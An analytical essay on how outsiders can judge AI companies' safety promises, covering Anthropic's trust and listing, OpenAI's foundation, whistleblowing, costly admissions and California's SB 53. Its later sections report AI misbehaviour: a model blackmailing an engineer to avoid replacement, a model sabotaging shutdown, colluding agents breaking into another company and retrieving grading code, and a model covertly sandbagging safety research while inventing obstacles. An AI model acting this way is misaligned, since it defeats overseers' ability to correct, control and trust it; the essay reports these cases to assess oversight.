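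The trust doesn't decide on releases. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who would make sure that both had approved the report before the launch, and how they would settle a disagreement.

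The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit rule that management must defer to the board on a risky release. The trust's main power is to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That would be too slow to stop a launch that is days away, though a chief executive who expects to answer to the trust later may be more careful now.

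### What investors can insist on

Outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for at least a year, and must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. In 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company had said only that stockholders needed a "sufficient percentage" for a "sufficient period".

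Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so 10% of the whole company would be worth $150 billion. The real threshold is lower because some large partners hold shares without votes, but it is probably still tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, New York City's public pension funds hold about $300 billion in total. Investors who first bought shares at the listing on 19 November 2026 cannot qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' voting company can also enforce the agreement, but a worried shareholder's complaint might well be about one of them.

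Some investors therefore made their demands before the listing, while Anthropic still needed buyers. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee those pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, had asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the offering, and on 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious.

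Anthropic went ahead with the listing nine days later. It had fairly clearly rejected the request for a pause, though that doesn't show it ignored the underlying concerns. These investors were unusual in wanting the company to slow down, since shareholders more often complain that growth is too slow. The founders' control protects Anthropic from pressure in either direction.

### OpenAI's foundation

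OpenAI gives a body outside management more direct power to stop a launch. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

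The attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand such conditions because OpenAI began as a charity and they had the power to challenge its restructuring. One condition is that when the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance the two. OpenAI also can't quietly drop these conditions the way it could drop one of its own policies.

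But at OpenAI too, the chief executive or a designee makes the first decision, after an internal staff group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The committee has to notice a problem and step in. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

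OpenAI has partly dealt with this problem. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee who joined in September 2026, though he can attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

The other American labs have no comparable body. Google DeepMind has internal councils that review its models, but it belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and xAI is part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Any of these men could stop a dangerous release, probably faster than Anthropic's trust could, but nobody inside the company could overrule him if he wanted to go ahead.

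### When a board said no

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had fired him then left.

An independent review later attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so it isn't evidence about how the board would have handled a dangerous model. It does show that a legal power can have little effect if staff and investors refuse to accept its use. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Anthropic's employees have shares too, which matters because they may get the deciding vote on one of the trust's directors.

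Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think such guardians can do active harm. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes their main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could defend the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales by the brand's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees a similar result at OpenAI, where the directors thought Altman couldn't lead the company safely, but he stayed and they left.

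Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, under the terms in force before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. He expects this to limit how strongly the trustees oppose investors, which makes a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 board crisis less likely. But the trustees are also most likely to back down when a delay would cost investors the most, and those are the cases the public should worry about. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start their own AI companies, didn't set up a similar oversight body at either company.

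### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma suggests three tests of a company's power to pause: someone must have clear authority to stop a launch, the company must be able to afford the delay, and anyone who bypasses the rules must face consequences. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on authority, because its agreement names the body that can halt a release. Neither company has publicly explained what evidence would require a halt, or what would have to change before the launch could resume.

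Sharma proposes that finance chiefs work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. Mowshowitz reports that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and $131 billion on hand. If a delay wiped out a quarter's growth at that rate, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion of revenue, which it could plainly survive.

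Anthropic's future bills are much larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will owe most of this whether or not a model comes out on time. It could afford a single delay, but a pause of several years would leave it paying for computers without the income it had counted on. The people deciding may also care more about their own shares than about the company's finances, so Sharma asks what a delay would do to executives' pay.

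Companies do delay or restrict models, as the following cases show, but they rarely disclose what it cost them.

| Case | Who decided | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept its first Claude model back in 2022 | The company | Possible early revenue, amount unknown |
| OpenAI postponed a free downloadable model in July 2025 for more safety tests | The company | About three weeks, and no direct sales |
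| Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 | The company | Wider sales, partly offset by publicity |
| Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 | The US government, through export controls | 19 days without a key product |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November 2026 | The company | At least six weeks, though its shares rose that morning |

The Fable 5 case probably hurt the most. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* describes employees rushing to Washington while the company was preparing to sell shares without one of its main products on the market. But Anthropic didn't choose that loss. It had dismissed the government's concern that people could get around the model's safeguards, so the case is evidence of what a regulator can do, not of the company's restraint.

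In the other four cases, management made the decision itself. There is no publicly documented case of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee stopping a launch that management wanted. Perhaps management never proposed a launch that either body would have blocked, or perhaps the two bodies were reluctant to interfere. OpenAI's committee could help outsiders judge which explanation applies to it by publishing how many releases it reviewed each year and how often it asked for changes.

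The clearest known bypass of a release check happened in 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. There is no sign that anyone was penalized, and the public learned of it only because a former employee was free to talk.

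### What OpenAI's former staff had signed

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused so that he would be free to speak, although he expected to lose his shares, which he estimated made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

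Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents containing the threat, with his signature on them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their shares and released most of them from the agreements.

People who had signed these agreements couldn't complain about OpenAI or explain why they were quiet, so their silence was misleading. Until May 2024, an outsider could have seen that dozens of people had left the company and hardly any had complained about its safety practices, and concluded that those practices were probably fine. Such agreements do less damage when everyone knows about them, because outsiders can at least ignore the silence.

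Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024, after a critic raised the matter online, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement terms, and that some of the agreements were unclear about whether they could disclose the terms. He said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise is good by the standards of such policies because it is specific and a former employee who received a threatening letter could show it to a journalist.

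### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it, and can't be relied on to do so voluntarily. Ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help much because it covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

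They asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who thinks a danger justifies a leak may be wrong about the danger, and the leak may also reveal a trade secret or a method of attack. The letter tried to address these risks by asking staff to protect trade secrets and to use internal channels first, if suitable ones exist. A company that offers no trustworthy channel has weaker grounds to object when an employee goes to the press.

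OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It includes an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so only after the reports about its exit agreements. Anthropic has since published one too. Other companies have general codes of conduct with procedures for reporting misconduct, but a code written to address bribery and harassment may not help an engineer who thinks a legal release is too dangerous.

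A published complaints policy lets outsiders check whether staff complaints can reach anyone above management, but it doesn't show what happens to those complaints. A company could publish how many safety concerns its staff raised in a year, how many reached the board, and how many changed a decision, without naming anyone. Some state laws now protect staff who make certain reports, so they no longer depend entirely on the company's goodwill.

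### What a resignation shows

Safety researchers often leave AI companies. The number of departures is weak evidence of trouble by itself, though journalists often treat it as a warning sign. People also leave for money, a new idea or a rest. Suppose that each year 15% of safety researchers leave a careful company and 25% leave a careless one. The chance that exactly four people leave a team of twenty in a year is then about 18% at the careful company and 19% at the careless one, so an outsider who knows only that four people left has learned almost nothing about which kind of company it is.

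What employees say when they leave can be more useful, if others can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to its 20%. Outsiders had no means of checking whether OpenAI kept its promise, and they learned from its staff that the company had probably broken it.

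Leike soon joined Anthropic. One could discount his criticism because he was about to work for a competitor, or give it more weight because he had seen OpenAI from the inside and chose a company he presumably thought was more careful. Kokotajlo's criticism is harder to dismiss, because he was ready to give up most of his family's wealth to make it. An employee with only a minor grievance would be unlikely to do that.

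Vaguer statements are harder to use as evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He may have meant something serious at Anthropic, or the difficulty of living up to one's ideals anywhere. He didn't name a promise the company had broken, so outsiders have nothing specific to check.

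People who stay at a company also provide evidence, though it is biased. Anthropic's seven founders were all still there when it filed its offering, while most of OpenAI's have left. The Anthropic founders' staying might reflect confidence in how the company handles risk, but it has also made them extremely rich. Employees with shares in a company have a reason to keep quiet about its problems, even if they never signed a promise to. Former employees who have sold their shares and are free to criticise are probably the best placed to speak frankly, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

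## Do a company's own warnings and admissions count as evidence?

Criticism of an AI company is more believable when the critic stands to lose by making it, and sometimes the critic is the company itself. Similarly, American courts usually refuse secondhand statements but can admit one if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. An AI company that calls its technology dangerous, or admits that a model misbehaved, seems to be making this kind of statement. But a company that warns that AI may soon escape human control is also telling investors that the AI is extremely powerful, so outsiders have to work out whether the statement hurt the company at all.

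### Two warnings and a share offering

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon be able to design and train their own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. They thought it could bring enormous benefits, but also that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might get worse as each model built the next, until people lost control.

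Most of the evidence came from inside Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

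Claude was worse at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

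Anthropic thought the world should have the option of a pause, and it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was a much weaker commitment than Fortune (2026) suggested when it reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Nobody can yet verify whether developers have slowed down or paused, and Favaro and Clark pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They acknowledged that one lab could pause by itself immediately, but thought this would achieve much less than a joint pause.

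Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, though he did not propose that they stop training models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test in July. He worried that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading lab, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones.

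*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed about pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The four companies had endorsed a general direction, but none of the three rivals had promised to pause. Altman made a more specific commitment, saying that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

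Anthropic, by contrast, was preparing to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for an offering days before the June paper. By mid-September, it was expected to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). Politicians were also paying attention. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away.

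### Alarm, advertising or rule-making?

Amodei's warnings may be sincere. Olson writes that Anthropic's employees, including its chief executive, honestly believe their product could destroy humanity. Amodei's history supports this, since he was working on AI risks in 2016, long before he had a company to promote. But believing in the danger doesn't make someone careful, because a person who is terrified of powerful AI can still conclude that the safest course is to build it before anyone else does.

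Other people regard the warnings as marketing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the June paper was a genuine call to slow down, and that AI writing more code showed only that it was helpful. Parts of the paper do read like an advertisement, such as Favaro and Clark's claim that for one kind of research work Claude has "gone from super helpful to superhuman in under a year".

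An advertiser would have left out other parts. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. They admit that a striking result from research run by Claude didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and they disclose the unflattering 20% figure in a footnote. Investors also didn't treat the September warnings as good news, since markets around the world dipped the following Monday.

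A third group suspects the companies of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting rules written for their own benefit. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, and Bill Gurley, another investor, argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead and might also bring restrictions on the cheap Chinese models that many American businesses use. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

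A warning can be both sincere and self-interested. The investor Gavin Baker was sure that Amodei was sincere, and also thought his proposals "would be good for his business". A self-interested warning can also be true. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from warning people about fires, but fires are a real danger. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is should therefore look at the evidence behind the warning. METR's later study inside Anthropic is better evidence of acceleration than anything Anthropic published in June.

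### Would the company bind itself?

Motives matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the company. One way to judge them is by whether the company supports rules that would hurt its business.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who says that if the lab with the best model wants a slowdown, it should agree not to use that model for frontier AI research, while giving everyone else access to it. Anthropic was doing the opposite in June. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and his rule might not produce one, because rivals could use the lab's model to build a better one. But the rule would be a good test of sincerity, because the leading lab would make nearly all of the sacrifice. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very small step toward Howard's rule.

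Sacks proposed an easier test in September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Eleven weeks later Anthropic announced its six-week delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. That may be a better signal than the delay, because it leaves fewer researchers to improve models for as long as it lasts, though outsiders can't easily count them.

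Anthropic's private lobbying gave its critics better evidence. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws and let labs pay their own evaluators.

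*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. He said the power to block a model needed protection against abuse, but agreed that parts of the draft needed improvement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

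Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, since the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and an equally strong commercial reason to want a high bar. The draft therefore doesn't establish the company's motive, but it does undermine the idea that Anthropic reliably asks for the strictest rules it can get. The draft is also more informative than a speech, because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers and didn't expect the public to read it.

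The draft is only weak evidence that Anthropic planned to shut out rivals, because a high bar for blocking models would protect every developer, including its competitors. Critics could more plausibly charge that a mild federal law would have prevented stricter ones.

After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he also wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. That limit would bind Anthropic, but if it slowed every company equally, Anthropic would stay in the lead, so Sacks could still object. Anthropic would be more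 convincing if it supported a duty that falls hardest on whichever company has the most capable model.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

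The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and gave more detail in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Center's charges that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause alone, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

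About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Giansiracusa also signed, as did Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

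This range shows how widespread distrust of Anthropic is, but it doesn't make the charges true. The signatories would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, since Elmore wants it to halt its work and Verdon presumably wants it to stop frightening people. Most of them can't judge how careful the company is any better than other outsiders can. Some also have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on freely downloadable models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI.

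The charges vary in strength. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite of the pause pledge, which Anthropic published and explained, though it fits the wider exception that the company had put in a footnote in 2024. The leaked draft gives the lobbying charge some support. The charge about investors is the most useful for judging the warnings, because a company gives up little by announcing a fact that can attract shareholders as well as frighten the public.

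Amodei answered much of this twelve days later in his second essay on pacing. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that his phrase "race to the top" refers to good practices spreading through competition, not to building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and the rejected companies could confirm it, but so far the evidence is mostly Anthropic's account of its own influence.

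The statement targets only Anthropic, although xAI and several other companies have much worse safety records. Its organisers justify this by saying that only Anthropic portrays itself as an AI safety company. It is fair to hold a company to its own claims, but other companies may conclude that they would attract less criticism by claiming less.

### The model that chose blackmail

Admissions of specific failures are harder to turn into advertising. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail someone in a test. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test. Anthropic gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences,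 it frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

Anthropic published this in a 120-page system card at launch. News outlets ran headlines saying that the model "will scheme", and people on social media also objected to a test in which it reported unethical behaviour to the authorities. Some wrote that the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Goldman noted that the scenarios were fictional and helped the company find problems to fix, but people who read only the headlines could easily miss that.

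The model was on sale, so outsiders might eventually have discovered the behaviour, but only if they had thought to build a similar scenario. Within days, for example, Palisade Research, an outside group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The next month Anthropic ran a similar blackmail scenario on several companies' models, and found that those from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek often chose blackmail too. So the public had associated an industry-wide problem mainly with the company that reported it.

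### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to attack it. Altman acknowledged the breach the same month, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, not to steal the answers. Amodei compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective" because some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He also wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

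The break-in would almost certainly have become public, because the victim was another company with no reason to keep OpenAI's secrets. The number of agents and their apparent motives might have stayed secret, because the evidence was mostly in OpenAI's own records. Some critics consider METR too close to the labs, but a report that hundreds of a company's agents joined an attack does not help that company.

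Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related episode. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed a test's settings and retrieved private grading code. There was no outside victim to report it, so the public depended much more on OpenAI's willingness to disclose it.

### The model that did worse on safety research

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

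The drop in Astra's performance was associated with its ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, sound alarming out of context, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. The larger problem was that Astra did worse without telling anyone, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

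Astra had been on the market since September at the latest, so OpenAI announced the problem at least five weeks after releasing it. That isn't necessarily a long delay for a problem that takes careful experiments to find, though outsiders don't know when staff first became suspicious. An outside safety researcher might have noticed that Astra's work was poor, but would probably have assumed that the task was too hard. Only a controlled comparison could show that the model did worse because of the subject, and few customers would think to run one.

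Unlike a warning about superhuman AI, this report has little promotional value. A customer who reads it learns that the model may do a job badly on purpose and hide that it did so. The report also casts doubt on any safety research that OpenAI had already used Astra for.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a company discovers something embarrassing about its model. Publishing the finding would lose it 10 points through bad press and lost customers, while hiding it would lose 40 points if the finding came out and nothing otherwise. If the chance of it coming out is *p*, the company loses 40*p* points on average by hiding it, so a company that cares only about its own interests will publish only if *p* is above 25%.

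| What the company has discovered (invented figures) | Chance that it comes out anyway | Average cost of silence | Cost of publishing | What a purely selfish company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its agents broke into another company | 90% | 36 | 10 | Publishes |
| Its model chose blackmail in a private test | 5% | 2 | 10 | Stays silent |

A selfish company would therefore admit to the break-in and hide the test. So admitting something that would have come out anyway is poor evidence that a company is careful.

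For the selfish company to publish the blackmail test, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 5% to above 25%, the penalty for hiding the test would have to rise from 40 points to above 200, or the loss from publishing would have to fall from 10 points to below 2. Evaluators based inside the company and former employees who are free to talk raise the chance of discovery. Journalists and customers affect the loss from publishing, mostly by how they treat companies that come forward.

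Companies can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Suppose two companies each have a model with ten hidden flaws. One tests thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other runs a few quick tests, finds two and publishes neither. Anyone who counts published flaws will conclude that the second company's model is safer.

Goldman worried in 2025 that the reaction to the blackmail test would lead other companies to say less. Some companies did become less open that year, but Anthropic kept publishing bad results, and OpenAI's report on Astra is at least as embarrassing as the blackmail test. Perhaps both companies expect regulators, recruits and large customers to value candour more than the headlines suggest. Candour may also be getting riskier, since California has now sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

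Aviation offers a partial solution. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested that the AI industry should measure success as airlines do, by how long it has gone without a crash. Airlines became so safe partly because the authorities made it less risky to admit mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This encourages pilots to report near misses, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

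### Which statements were costly enough?

A statement passes the cost criterion if it hurt the company more than silence would have. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody outside the companies knows how much each statement hurt them.

| Statement | Would it have come out anyway? | Net cost to the company | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warnings of June and September 2026 | Partly, since other companies were reporting similar trends | Low, and possibly a benefit | No |
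| Anthropic's blackmail test | Perhaps, if an outsider had built a similar test | Moderate: ridicule and distrust, partly offset by a reputation for openness | Narrowly |
| OpenAI's admission of the Hugging Face break-in | Almost certainly | Silence would probably have cost more | No |
| The details in METR's investigation | Probably not | High | Yes |
| OpenAI's report on Astra | Probably not | High, with little promotional value | Yes, the most clearly |

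Anthropic's warnings aren't evidence that the company is careful, even if Amodei means every word, because a careless company preparing to sell shares could have published them too. The actions that accompanied the warnings are better evidence. Anthropic let METR's staff into the building, which exposed it to findings it couldn't veto. OpenAI gave up a chance to raise a great deal of money when it decided not to sell shares in 2026, although staying private also let it avoid the kind of disclosure requirements that forced Anthropic to publish its trust agreement.

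The blackmail test only narrowly qualifies because Anthropic markets itself on safety, and a frank system card supports that image. OpenAI relies less on that image, so its report on Astra probably brought fewer benefits to offset the embarrassment. The report is good evidence that OpenAI was candid about this particular problem. It is also a reason to put somewhat less trust in OpenAI's other safety claims that depend on Astra's work or on the monitoring that missed the problem.

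## Can law make a promise credible?

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise usually faces only some bad publicity. Legislators can make the consequences harsher by requiring companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and tell the truth, and by letting someone outside the company punish a breach. Even a company that cares little about safety will then keep its promise if it fears the penalty enough.

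How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

*chance that someone detects a breach × penalty > gain from the breach*

Suppose a company could gain $100 million by launching a model before finishing its safety tests. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty would have to be more than $200 million to deter the company. If secrecy cut that chance to 5%, the penalty would have to be more than $2 billion. So a law that makes companies disclose more can be as effective as one that fines them more.

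### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (GovBuddy, *SB 53*).

Such a company must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including danger thresholds, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models used only by its own staff. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. This rule would make it hard for Google to repeat its 2025 delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law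 exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but an "experimental" model available to hundreds of millions of people would be unlikely to qualify.

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently loosen its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later.

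The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as formal documents. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This defence would probably cover Anthropic's inaccurate sentence about its staff survey, which a court might also consider too minor to be material.

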